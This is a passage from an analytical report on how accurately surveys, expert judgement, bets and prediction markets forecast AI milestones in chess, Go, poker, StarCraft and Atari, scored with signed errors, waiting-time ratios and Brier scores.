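| David Levy | 2014 | +17 years | 0.3 |
| David Cahlander | Never | Infinite | 0 |

The mean is five years later than the median, even though it leaves out everyone who said "never", so some very late dates must have pulled it up. With about 40 dates, changing one answer from 2005 to 2100 raises the mean by 2.4 years and doesn't move the median. The median was a much better forecast than the mean.

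The median answer was also safer than relying on a single expert. Levy was an obvious person to ask, but his answer was twenty years later than the date from his own 1986 graph.

The median forecast at the computer chess championship was slightly too late, even though the respondents were not a neutral sample and could have been too optimistic. Many had spent years on their programs, and Deep Thought won all five of its games at the event. Their median matched the most common guess at the 1981 tournament, which was around 2000, so the expected wait had fallen from 19 years to 11. Go enthusiasts, by contrast, later kept saying "ten years".

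The distinction Usenet readers drew in 1993 between winning a game and winning a match also mattered for the survey. Hyatt, who later moved his own date back to 2010–2020, said he had taken the question to mean a match for the title. He thought several programs were already likely to win at least one game out of 20 against Kasparov, so the other reading would have produced a far earlier date. The two milestones came close together, so the ambiguity did little harm.

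### Go programmers in 1997 and Go players in 2015

In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. We can't score their forecasts because computer-go.info does not list the dates they predicted. It does quote John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, who found the estimates so optimistic that he offered to bet that no program would beat him in a match before 2011.

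One likely source of shared error was disagreement about how strong programs already were. The site's history puts the best programs of 1997 at around 1 kyu, one grade below the 1 dan target, while its graph page puts HandTalk at about 6 kyu. At the long-run pace of one stone a year, a program would have reached 1 dan in 1998 starting from 1 kyu, or in 2003 starting from 6 kyu. Zen held 1 dan on the KGS server in 2009, so both dates are too early, but starting from the higher estimate nearly doubles the error.

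A later poll shows the opposite bias. In June 2015, phillip1882 (2015) asked on a Go forum when programs would reach 9 dan (*when do you think computers 9 dan?*). Three of the 21 voters chose 2020, eight 2025, six 2030 and four 2035 or later. The median is 2025. If "9 dan" means the level of a top professional, AlphaGo reached it in March 2016, so the median forecast has a signed error of +9 years and a waiting-time ratio of 0.07.

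These voters were Go players rather than developers of Go programs. The poll was also flawed because its earliest option was 2020, so nobody could vote for the right answer. Members pointed out that it was unclear which 9 dan rank the question referred to. One wondered whether the best programs might already be 9 dan on Tygem, where ranks are easier to reach than on KGS, but another thought this very unlikely.

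The discussion was more informative than the votes. One member argued that Go programs had improved in jumps, each following a new idea, and that the next jump was therefore unpredictable. The same member suggested that a neural network might propose a few candidate moves, with Monte Carlo tree search used to choose between them, which is close to how AlphaGo worked. Another member voted for 2030, impressed by the mistaken belief that a program had beaten Cho Chikun with three handicap stones, and later discovered that the program had lost that game.

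Mistakes like that one can cancel out in a large poll, but more votes would not have corrected for information that all the voters lacked. DeepMind had not yet announced AlphaGo, so they were judging from Zen and Crazy Stone. The poll closed on 3 October 2015, the same month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

### Machine-learning researchers in 2016

The largest set of survey forecasts about games comes from people who mostly did not work on them. In May and June 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Respondents had somewhat fewer citations and fewer years in the field than non-respondents, though neither trait predicted when people expected human-level AI.

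The questionnaire covered 32 milestones, eight of them about games, and each researcher received four at random. A specialist in image recognition might therefore be asked about StarCraft. Only 24 people forecast the StarCraft milestone. The table gives the main game milestones as the researchers saw them, with dates counted from mid-2016.

| Milestone | Answers | Years to a 50% chance | Forecast date |
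|---|---|---|---|
| "Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best human players" | 39 | 3 | Mid-2019 |
| "Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker" | 37 | 3.6 | Start of 2020 |
| "Beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", with "a video of the screen" as input | 24 | 6 | Mid-2022 |
| "Outperform professional game testers on all Atari games using no game-specific knowledge" | 38 | 8.8 | Early 2025 |
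| "Defeat the best Go players", after training on only as many games as those players have played | 42 | 17.6 | Start of 2034 |

The Go item included the comparison that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life.

Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. This definition separates what labs can do from what they find worth doing. It also makes the forecasts hard to check, since a task that nobody attempts may still be feasible.

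Poker has the clearest result. Pluribus's developers reported its wins over professionals in July 2019, half a year before the forecast date, which gives a waiting-time ratio of 0.9. A strict judge could still object that Pluribus played at tables of six, while the main event of the World Series of Poker is a long tournament with larger tables.

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat a human baseline on all 57 Atari games in the standard test set. If those games are representative of the hundreds that exist, the forecast was about five years too late, with a ratio of 0.4.

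For StarCraft, it is debatable whether the forecast was too early or too late. If AlphaStar's wins over two professionals in December 2018 count, the forecast was three and a half years too late. But AlphaStar did not play from a video of the screen, and although it reached Grandmaster level, it did not show that it could beat the very best players half the time. If the milestone requires both, it had not been reached by the forecast date, and the forecast was too early.

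The researchers expected the milestone for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, to come first. Programs still hadn't beaten the best players in mid-2023, four years after the forecast date.

By the end of 2026, the poker milestone has been met, and so has the Atari milestone as it is usually interpreted. The latest published assessments of the other three date from 2023, when no program had publicly met any of them. All three may well be feasible now, given how much more capable AI has become, but labs have had little reason to demonstrate it.

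### Two ways to ask and two ways to pool

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked half its respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. It asked the other half for the chance that the milestone would be reached within 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both versions, but the survey lists the medians for each version separately, and they often differ.

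Among the main game items, answers to the two versions of the question differed most for Go with human amounts of practice. People who named years gave it a 50% chance within 8.5 years. Those who named probabilities gave it 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50, which implies a 50% chance within roughly 41 years. The published figure of 17.6 years combines the answers of two groups with very different views. For beating novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play, one group gave a 90% chance within ten years and the other gave 40%. For outperforming testers on all Atari games, both gave 50%.

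A difference this large suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind and worked one out to fit the question. Averaging the two versions hides this problem without showing which is more accurate.

The forecast dates also depend on how the answers are pooled. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the chance of success rises with time. They then averaged the curves year by year and found when the average reached 50%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), which reports a 2019 repeat of the survey, instead takes the median of the curves' shape and scale parameters, because a few extreme respondents have less influence on a median. Applied to the 2016 answers, this method gives mid-2021 for poker and late 2033 for all Atari games, compared with the start of 2020 and early 2025 in the original paper.

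The Atari forecast thus differs by more than eight years between the two methods, a gap larger than most of the errors in this section, and in this case the median did worse. Both methods also use a type of curve that always reaches 100% eventually, so they turn a respondent's belief that a task may never be possible into a distant date.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) graded all 32 milestones in February 2023 and calculated a Brier score for the median answers. He used only the version with fixed probabilities, because the shortest deadline in the other version was still three years away. About six and a half years had passed since the survey, but he scored the forecasts at 5.5 years to allow labs one year to carry out a feasible task.

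For each milestone, he used the highest probability whose date had arrived. The median respondent gave the StarCraft milestone a 10% chance of being reached within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten, so he counted it as a 50% forecast. The milestone covering all Atari games had a 10% chance within five years and 50% within ten, so he counted it as a 10% forecast.

By his count, the researchers expected about nine milestones and ten had happened. Their Brier score was 0.21. To test whether they had expected milestones too early or too late, he multiplied each predicted wait by 1.5, which worsened the score to 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in his article), and then divided each by 1.5, which worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that the researchers had the overall pace about right. However, the evidence is weaker than these scores imply, because applying his stated rounding rule to his own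 table reproduces the 0.21 but gives only about 0.24 for the longer waits and 0.25 for the shorter ones.

Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which he took as a slight sign that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. A tougher comparison is with a forecaster who expects nine successes but doesn't know which, and so gives every milestone a 28% chance. That forecaster scores 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The researchers did well mainly because they predicted how many milestones would be reached, and their predictions of which ones added little.

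The eight game items score 0.20 and the other 24 score 0.22, so games were not clearly easier to forecast. With so few items, though, one disputed grade can change the result completely.

| Grades used | Eight game items | All 32 items |
|---|---|---|
| Levermore's own | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| StarCraft met | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| All Atari games met | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| World Series of Poker not met | 0.30 | 0.24 |
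| Explaining a program's moves not met | 0.10 | 0.19 |

StarCraft is the most disputed item, but whether it is marked as met makes no difference because it counts as a 50% forecast. Atari's status matters a lot, and Levermore marked it as unmet, while Zhang and colleagues counted Atari and poker as the two milestones that had happened by January 2022.

The item on explaining moves, which requires a machine to explain its play to a layman, is closer to a language task than a game. The other seven items score 0.11. Levermore graded only one of them as having happened, so a forecaster who gave each a 10% chance would have scored almost as well, at 0.12.

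For the other half of the respondents, the ten-year deadline passed in mid-2026. They had given Angry Birds a 90% chance, StarCraft and poker 70% each, all Atari games 50% and Go 10%. Counting poker and Atari as met, these five forecasts score 0.33 if the other three tasks are still infeasible, which is worse than the 0.25 from giving every task a 50% chance. If a leading lab could now manage Angry Birds and StarCraft but not Go, they score 0.09, which is very good. The score therefore depends on whether a task counts as feasible only once it has been demonstrated.

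### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

The organizers repeated the questions in summer 2022, with 738 respondents. Alexander (2023) compared the new medians with the old ones in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The table lists the game items, using the fixed-probabilities version for 2016.

| Milestone | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | +8 years |
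| Go with human amounts of practice | 2024–25 | 2032 | +7.5 years |
| Half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | +6 years |
| A random new game, at novice level | 2026 | 2032 | +6 years |
| Explaining a program's moves | 2026 | 2031 | +5 years |
| StarCraft II | 2021 | 2025 | +4 years |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | +4 years |
| All Atari games | 2026 | 2027 | +1 year |

If respondents in 2022 had predicted the same number of years until each milestone as respondents did in 2016, every date would have moved by six years. The median shift was 5.5 years for the game milestones and three years for all 32 milestones. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also taken part in 2016, so the shift was not mainly due to individuals changing their minds. Each group seems instead to have judged how hard a task sounded and converted that into a conventional number of years.

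Some postponement was reasonable because, read strictly, the Angry Birds and StarCraft milestones had not been met by their forecast dates, and labs had turned to language models. But these reasons don't explain the poker forecast. In 2022, the median respondent expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not be about something already done, or they may have read the milestone more strictly than the graders did.

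Alexander tested the first explanation with five tasks that AI had not yet achieved during the survey but that ChatGPT achieved about three months after it ended. Respondents had expected one of them, explaining a program's moves, to take nine years, and the other four to take between four and ten. They were therefore badly wrong even when the question was not a trick. He suspects that the 2016 survey's good result was partly luck, because conventional guesses of five or ten years happened to fit the period after 2016 but not the period after 2022.

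*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in October 2023, after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations. The forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Forecasts for 21 of the 32 repeated milestones also moved earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier.

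None of the eight game forecasts changed by a statistically significant amount in the version with fixed probabilities, though the estimates for StarCraft and all Atari games moved slightly later. Sampling error is a less convincing explanation for forecasting errors than it was in 2016, since about 250 people answered each item. Adding four conferences to the original two changed seven of the game forecasts by about half a year or less, but changed the forecast for all Atari games by 4.5 years. The pooled forecast still put the World Series of Poker in the future, even though each question received ten times as many answers as StarCraft had in 2016.

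## Wagers, odds and prediction markets

Bettors risk money or points, unlike most survey respondents, so they should think harder about their answers, and people who know little about the subject should be more inclined to stay out. Some bets on games ran for a decade or more and tested whether people could foresee progress. Others opened only weeks or days before a match, when the program already existed, so they tested whether people could judge its current strength.

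### Turning stakes into probabilities

If a bettor risks *a* to win *b*, the bet breaks even when the chance of winning is

break-even probability = a / (a + b).

An even-money bet breaks even at a 50% chance of winning, so someone who accepts one shows only that they think they are more likely to win than lose. Someone who was 95% sure of winning could risk £500 to win £26 and expect to roughly break even.

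Bookmakers' odds convert in the same way. Odds of 4-to-1 against a program mean that a bettor risks 1 to win 4, which implies a probability of 1/5, or 20%. These probabilities are slightly too high because bookmakers build in a profit. In January 2011, Bodog's *IBM Computer Favourite to Jeopardize Human Rivals* (2011) listed odds of 5-to-2 against each of the two human champions due to play IBM's Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which implies 2/7, or 28.6%, for each. Watson was "odds-on", which means above 50%, so the three probabilities add up to more than 107%.

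In a prediction market, traders set the price. The legal scholar Tom W. Bell describes a version in which a bank sells a pair of coupons for $1. One pays $1 if a claim proves true, the other if it proves false. A buyer keeps one coupon and sells the other. If "true" coupons trade at 60 cents, traders who put the chance above 60% expect to profit by buying, and those who put it lower expect to profit by selling. The price therefore settles near a compromise between their beliefs.

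Prediction markets work poorly when few people trade. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, ran a small real-money market for its supporters. According to the institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000), the gathering added $1,300 to the market. A new claim that someone would copy a human mind into a computer before 2030 stood at 20–60%, a range too wide to be very useful.

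A long wait can also make a winning bet a bad investment. Suppose a trader in August 1997 was certain that a computer would beat the best Go player in March 2016. A 60-cent coupon would pay $1 on that date, but 60 cents in a bank would have grown to $1.49 at an illustrative 5% interest rate. The trader should therefore refuse the coupon unless the market pays interest on stakes. Play money avoids this problem but gives people less reason to be careful.

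### Levy's ten-year bet

In August 1968, David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a leading AI researcher, in a game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. The two men bet £500, then worth $1,250, according to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982). The party's host, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

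Levy was earning £895 a year, so he was risking more than half his salary. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), he recalled being "absolutely certain" of winning. He had easily beaten a chess program a few weeks earlier. Two more researchers later joined the bet and Michie doubled his share, raising the total to £1,250. When the ten years were up, Levy made a new five-year bet for $1,000 with the computer scientist Daniel McCracken.

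No program beat Levy in a match until Deep Thought did in 1989. The table treats each bet as a forecast for the bet's final year.

| Bettor against Levy | Year of bet | Deadline | Signed error | Waiting-time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John McCarthy and Donald Michie | 1968 | 1978 | −11 years | 2.1 |
| Seymour Papert | About 1969 | 1978 | −11 years | 2.2 |
| Ed Kozdrowicki | About 1971 | 1978 | −11 years | 2.6 |
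| Donald Michie, doubling his stake | About 1974 | 1978 | −11 years | 3.8 |
| Daniel McCracken | 1979 | 1984 | −5 years | 2.0 |

Papert had offered to bet on five years instead of ten, which would have given an error of −15 years and a ratio of 4. Levy turned the offer down as unfair to Papert.

The bettors in the table were all too optimistic about computers, but they were not a representative sample of experts. Levy said he normally bet only when he expected to win, so he looked for people whose forecasts he thought were wrong. Researchers who agreed with him had no reason to bet, so the wagers don't include their forecasts.

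The bettors could also influence the result. Michie raised his stake because he planned to help build the winning program, and made a side bet that he would. Levy's bet was partly a forecast of how well he would prepare. He spent the decade studying how chess programs played, and by 1978 he had developed a strategy of making quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for a program to calculate.

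David Levy settled the bet in Toronto in 1978 by beating the program Chess 4.7 by 3½–1½. He nearly lost the first game but drew it. Leading 2½–½ after three games, he tried sharp tactical play in the fourth and lost. Nobody had written down the terms of the bet, and if a single lost game had been enough, he could have lost the bet by playing this way.

The match was less close than this suggests. By the Elo formula, a 70% score implies a rating advantage of 147 points. Levy thought his real advantage was at least 200 points and that he could have won 3½–½ by playing safely, which would imply an advantage of 338 points.

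After beating Cray Blitz in 1984 to win the second bet, he stopped betting because he could see that programs were getting stronger. Instead he put up $1,000 toward a $5,000 prize for the first team whose program beat him, and *Omni* magazine provided the rest. He was slightly too cautious, since a third five-year bet made early in 1984 would have expired some months before Deep Thought beat him 4–0 at the end of 1989. He had predicted the exact score of that match.

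McCarthy paid, but told Levy he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him and the strongest programs of 1978 relied on brute-force search. Kozdrowicki never paid. A handshake bet doesn't require anyone to set money aside for ten years, but the winner has to trust the loser to pay.

### Tromp's bet and the missing program

The Tromp–Cook bet shows that a bettor can win with a forecast that was nearly wrong. In 1997, John Tromp offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Darren Cook accepted, and they staked $1,000.

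Tromp and Cook had not specified how powerful the computer could be, only that Cook had to bring it to the playing site, so in 2010, according to computer-go.info, they had to negotiate the details. Tromp agreed to a $5,000 limit on the hardware. They then settled on a match of up to seven games, in which Cook had to use a computer in the room for the first two but could connect to a remote one for the rest. Tromp had also improved from Dutch 1 kyu to European 2 dan since making the bet, so the programs had to beat a stronger player.

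Tromp won the first four games, all against the program Many Faces of Go. A stronger program, Zen, held 3 dan on the KGS server and should have been able to beat Tromp, according to computer-go.info, but Zen's author had decided not to enter it.

Thirteen months later Tromp played Zen in a best-of-five rerun over the internet and lost 3–1. Zen was then ranked 4 to 5 dan on KGS, according to the American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012).

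If 2012 is the year a program first beat Tromp, Cook's side of the bet has a signed error of −2 years and a waiting-time ratio of 15/13, or 1.2. That is better than almost any expert forecast for Go. Yet Cook lost the whole $1,000, as he would have if programs had taken another thirty years, because the outcome of an even bet depends only on whether the event happens before the deadline.

It is less clear whether Zen would have won in 2010. With the two-grade correction for KGS ranks that readers of *Computers are very good at the game of Go* proposed, Zen was about European 1 dan in 2010, slightly weaker than Tromp, and 2 to 3 dan at the time of the rerun, equal to him or slightly stronger. The rerun is weak evidence, because a program exactly as strong as Tromp would win a best-of-five match by at least 3–1 almost a third of the time. Tromp would probably have been the favorite in 2010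 even against Zen, but by much less than the 4–0 score suggests.

### The Foresight Exchange's price for Go

A market price can show how likely people think an event is, which an even bet cannot. On 20 August 1997, about a week after a program beat the world Othello champion, someone on a mailing list asked how long it would take for a program to do the same at Go. Finney (1997), in *Computers and games*, replied with a price from the Foresight Exchange, an online market where people traded with play money. The price implied a chance of about 60% that a computer would become Go champion before 2020.

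If AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol or Ke Jie counts, the price has a Brier score of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a coin toss. If "become the Go champion" required an official title, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

The price also implies a rough date. If the chance of a computer champion was the same every year, a 60% chance by the start of 2020 means a 50% chance by mid-2014. If the yearly chance started at zero and rose steadily, the 50% point comes in early 2017. The second assumption is closer to Finney's reading that traders did not expect a computer champion soon. The first date is about two years before the Lee Sedol match, and the second is about one year after it. Piet Hut had guessed a hundred years just three weeks before the market showed this price.

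This is an impressive result for a forecast made almost nineteen years ahead, but one price can't show that the method works. The outcome was only 1.2 times as likely under a 60% forecast as under a 50% one, so it barely distinguishes an informed market from a coin toss. We would need many such prices to see whether events priced at 60% happen about 60% of the time.

We also don't know how reliable the price is. *Foresight Exchange* (2003), a blog post by a prospective player, describes shares that work like Bell's coupons, paying 1 or 0 depending on the outcome. One message about one day's price doesn't show how many people had traded at that price or how far apart the buyers' and sellers' offers were. If the offers had ranged from 20% to 60%, as they did for mind copying in the other market, the Brier score could be anything from 0.16 to 0.64.

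### AlphaGo's two surprises

Forecasting websites covered Go again in the months before the Lee Sedol match. Members of Metaculus and Good Judgment Open state probabilities instead of trading, and compete for points and rankings. Each site combines its members' probabilities into a crowd forecast.

Metaculus's *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) opened on 22 December 2015. The crowd's forecast was 30% until DeepMind announced in January that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, then rose to 90%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). The forecast's Brier score improved from 0.49 to 0.01. Averaged over the life of the question, the crowd scored slightly worse on Metaculus's own scale than a constant forecast of 50% would have.

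The Fan Hui match was already over when the question opened, so the 30% reflected DeepMind's secrecy more than a misjudgment of future progress. Real-money betting would not have corrected it unless someone who knew the result had placed a bet.

Forecasters could study AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui before the match against Lee. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters. The crowd gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning the match the day before the first game, and Metaculus gave it 64%. Both forecasts score about 0.12. Good Judgment Open lists 98% as its final forecast, but that came after AlphaGo had won two games, so it doesn't measure the crowd's foresight.

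Some of the site's most successful members were far less confident in AlphaGo. One superforecaster, a title for people with an excellent record, gave it a 10% chance and later 5%, a forecast that scores 0.90. This forecaster argued on Good Judgment Open that Lee was far stronger than Fan Hui and that chess programs had needed nine years to get from beating an International Master to beating Kasparov. Another member replied with the better argument that DeepMind had chosen the date and put up a $1 million prize, which it would hardly have done with a 5% chance of winning.

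A second superforecaster gave AlphaGo an 8% chance of winning, and the same member asked whether the forecaster would bet on it. At the proposed odds, the forecaster would win $2 if Lee won and lose $3 if AlphaGo won, for an expected profit of 0.92 × $2 − 0.08 × $3 = $1.60. On Good Judgment Open, the forecaster agreed that this was a "no-brainer" but would not bet, and admitted that part of the 8% was "playing the game".

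Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probabilities they believe, but this may not give them the best chance of ranking near the top. A forecaster who copies the crowd's 65% chance of an AlphaGo win will get the same score as the crowd whatever the result. One who says 8% will score 0.42 better than the crowd if Lee wins and 0.72 worse if AlphaGo wins. Someone who mainly wants to finish near the top may accept that gamble even without believing the 8%.

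Go players heavily favored Lee. In a forum poll, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, 80 of 113 voters picked Lee and 23 picked AlphaGo, but one member counted only 17 votes for AlphaGo just after the first game. The bitcoin betting site BitBet offered even odds. Forum members thought this was very good value for anyone backing Lee, though some doubted that the site would pay out.

One of them, CutFirstThinkLater, thought Lee was slightly more likely to win but was inclined to bet on AlphaGo because they expected most people to back Lee, which would make the odds on AlphaGo generous. Betting this way is sensible, so a bettor's choice doesn't always show whom they expect to win. CutFirstThinkLater changed their mind after looking at BitBet, where many people seemed to know little about Go but trusted Google. Those people turned out to be closer to the truth than the Go players.

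### Did the crowds favor the humans?

After AlphaGo won the first two games, forecasters may have overcorrected and underestimated Lee Sedol. In Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?*, 73 forecasters gave him a 25% chance, or about 9% per game. He won the fourth game. By the time AlphaGo played Ke Jie in 2017, Go players had also changed their minds. In a new poll by pookpooi, *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China*, 49 of 53 voters expected AlphaGo to beat Ke Jie, which it did.

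Poker is the clearest case of bettors favouring the humans. Libratus began its 20-day match against four professionals on 11 January 2017. In *Poker Play Begins in "Brains Vs. AI"*, Spice (2017) reported that betting sites were offering between 4-to-1 and 5-to-1 against Libratus, which implies a 17–20% chance of winning. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, Libratus finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead after 120,000 hands, or almost $15 a hand.

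Tuomas Sandholm, one of Libratus's two developers, had put its chances at about 50–50. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Tuomas Sandholm*, he recalled that the betting was still even after Libratus had won on each of the first three days. He thought people have too much confidence in human experts because they have seen how good those experts are, and find it hard to believe in a better machine until they see one.

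The odds were not unreasonable, though. Sandholm's previous program, Claudico, had lost a similar match in 2015. Luck also matters so much in this form of poker that Sandholm wanted more than 100,000 hands, and three days provided only about 18,000. Moving from 17–20% to 50% is a large change for so little play, because it means treating the results of those three days as four to five times more likely if Libratus was going to win the match than if it was going to lose. Both reports of the odds come from Sandholm, and neither gives the amount staked.

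| Question | Forecasters and date | Chance given to the machine | Result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats a Go professional in 2016 | Metaculus, before the Fan Hui news | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| AI beats a Go professional in 2016 | Metaculus, after the news | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Good Judgment Open, 8 March 2016 | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | BitBet, shortly before the match | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
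| AlphaGo wins all three remaining games | Metaculus, after two games | 75% | No | 0.56 |
| Libratus beats four professionals | Betting sites, 11 January 2017 | 17–20% | Yes | 0.64–0.69 |
| Libratus beats four professionals | Betting sites, after three days | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |

These forecasts favored humans in some contests and machines in others. The Go players and poker bettors favored the humans, while users of the general forecasting sites favored AlphaGo once they knew about its win against Fan Hui. Bodog made Watson the favorite in 2011, and Watson won. People who followed a game closely seem to have been slower to expect the machine to win, but two games are not enough to establish this.

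The machines won both of the main matches. If AlphaGo's true chance was 65% and Libratus's was 18%, both would win about 12% of the time, so the results are only mildly surprising and are not strong evidence that forecasters underestimated the machines. A wider review, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life and found weak evidence that forecasters had expected more AI progress than occurred.

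### StarCraft and games still to be won

In November 2019, weeks after AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) asked Metaculus members for a date. The question closed on 30 November 2023 without such a win. The crowd's last forecast was for a date after the deadline. This was correct but not very informative, because almost no time was left when it was made.

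DeepMind had stopped working on the game, so forecasters had to predict both whether anyone would try and whether a program could succeed. The same difficulty affects three Metaculus questions that were still open in October 2025.

| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI beats the best humans at Angry Birds | 41 | 19 May 2026 | April 2025 to November 2027 |
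| AI shown to be superhuman at the board game Diplomacy | 100 | 6 May 2027 | March 2026 to May 2029 |
| AI completes the puzzle game Portal 2 on its first attempt | 18 | 19 April 2029 | March 2027 to December 2032 |

In October 2025, the Angry Birds forecast still gave a 25% chance to dates before mid-April of that year, although those dates had passed and the question was still open. Forecasters who answer once and don't return leave old numbers in the average. In a market with real money and active traders, someone could profit by correcting those numbers.

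Play-money markets have the same weakness when few people take part. Manifold's *What is the next major competitive sport where AI beat top human* counts board games and mathematics contests as sports. In July 2025 traders gave the board game Settlers of Catan 3% and the strategy game Age of Empires II 1.6%. By April 2026 "Other" led at 90%, after about 4,600 units of play money had been traded in total. Traders evidently thought the listed contests were unlikely to come next, but the price doesn't indicate which contest would.

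## Do errors follow the method, the era or the game?

Some of the most accurate dates came from fitting curves, and some of the least accurate came from individual experts. That doesn't prove curve fitting is the better method, because forecasters used different methods in different decades and for different games. A fairer test compares forecasts that differ in only one of the three: method, decade or game.

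### The dated forecasts in one table

The table lists forecasts in which a named forecaster or group gave a date or deadline for a program to reach a stated level against humans. For a bet, the forecast is the deadline. The table leaves out answers of "never", individual survey answers, and dates that someone could have calculated at the time but nobody published. The one exception is the Foresight Exchange's price for Go, which appears as the range of dates it implied.

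In the 1993 Usenet discussion of Phelps and Whitley, Steven Edwards described betting $50 in 1985 that a chess program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. The machine Hitech reached it about a year before the deadline. Edwards then bet double or nothing that a computer would reach world champion level by the end of 1995, and lost.

| Made | Forecaster | Method | Milestone | Forecast | Actual | Signed error | Waiting-time ratio |
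|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | Judgement | Chess champion | 1968 | 1997 | −29 | 3.9 |
| 1963 | Averbakh | Judgement | Chess grandmaster | 1998 | 1988 | +10 | 0.7 |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie | Betting | Beating Levy at chess | 1978 | 1989 | −11 | 2.1 |
| 1978 | Levy | Judgement | Chess champion | 1988–1998 | 1997 | −9 to +1 | 0.95–1.9 |
| 1979 | McCracken | Betting | Beating Levy at chess | 1984 | 1989 | −5 | 2.0 |
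| 1981 | Newborn | Judgement | Chess champion | 1986 | 1997 | −11 | 3.2 |
| 1981 | Valvo | Judgement | Chess champion | 1991 | 1997 | −6 | 1.6 |
| 1981 | The Spracklens | Judgement | Chess champion | 1996 | 1997 | −1 | 1.1 |
| 1981 | Most common view | Judgement | Chess champion | 2000 | 1997 | +3 | 0.8 |
| 1981 | Thompson | Judgement | Chess champion | 2006–2011 | 1997 | +9 to +14 | 0.5–0.6 |
| 1985 | Edwards | Betting | Chess rating of 2400 | 1990 | About 1989 | +1 | 0.8 |
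| 1986 | Levy | Curve | Chess champion | 1994 | 1997 | −3 | 1.4 |
| 1988 | Kasparov | Judgement | Chess grandmaster | 2000 or later | 1988 | At least +12 | At most 0.07 |
| 1989 | Chess experts, median | Survey | Chess champion | 2000 | 1997 | +3 | 0.7 |
| 1989 | Levy | Judgement | Chess champion | 2014 | 1997 | +17 | 0.3 |
| About 1989 | Edwards | Betting | Chess champion | 1995 | 1997 | −2 | 1.3 |
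| 1990 | Deep Thought team | Hardware | Chess champion | 1992 | 1997 | −5 | 3.5 |
| 1990 | Kurzweil | Curve | Chess champion | 1998 | 1997 | +1 | 0.9 |
| 1990 | Adams | Judgement | Chess champion | 1994 | 1997 | −3 | 1.8 |
| 1993 | Hyatt | Judgement | Chess champion | 2010–2020 | 1997 | +13 to +23 | 0.15–0.24 |
| 1997 | Hut | Judgement | Go champion | 2097 | 2016 | +81 | 0.2 |
| 1997 | Cook | Betting | Beating Tromp at Go | 2010 | 2012 | −2 | 1.2 |
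| 1997 | Foresight Exchange | Betting | Go champion | 2014–2017 | 2016 | About 0 | About 1 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | Hardware | Go champion | 2017 | 2016 | +1 | 0.9 |
| 2011 | Yamashita | Curve | Go champion | 2015 | 2016 | −1 | 1.3 |
| 2012 | Go players, median | Survey | 7 dan on KGS | 2014 or earlier | 2016 | −2 or below | 1.9 or more |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Judgement | Go champion | 2024 | 2016 | +8 | 0.2 |
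| 2015 | Go players, median | Survey | 9 dan at Go | 2025 | 2016 | +9 | 0.07 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Survey | World Series of Poker | Start of 2020 | July 2019 | +0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers | Survey | StarCraft II | Mid-2022 | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |
| 2017 | Brundage | Judgement | StarCraft professional | End of 2018 | December 2018 | 0 | 1.0 |

If we count each range from its midpoint, 14 of the 31 forecasts were too early and 14 were too late.

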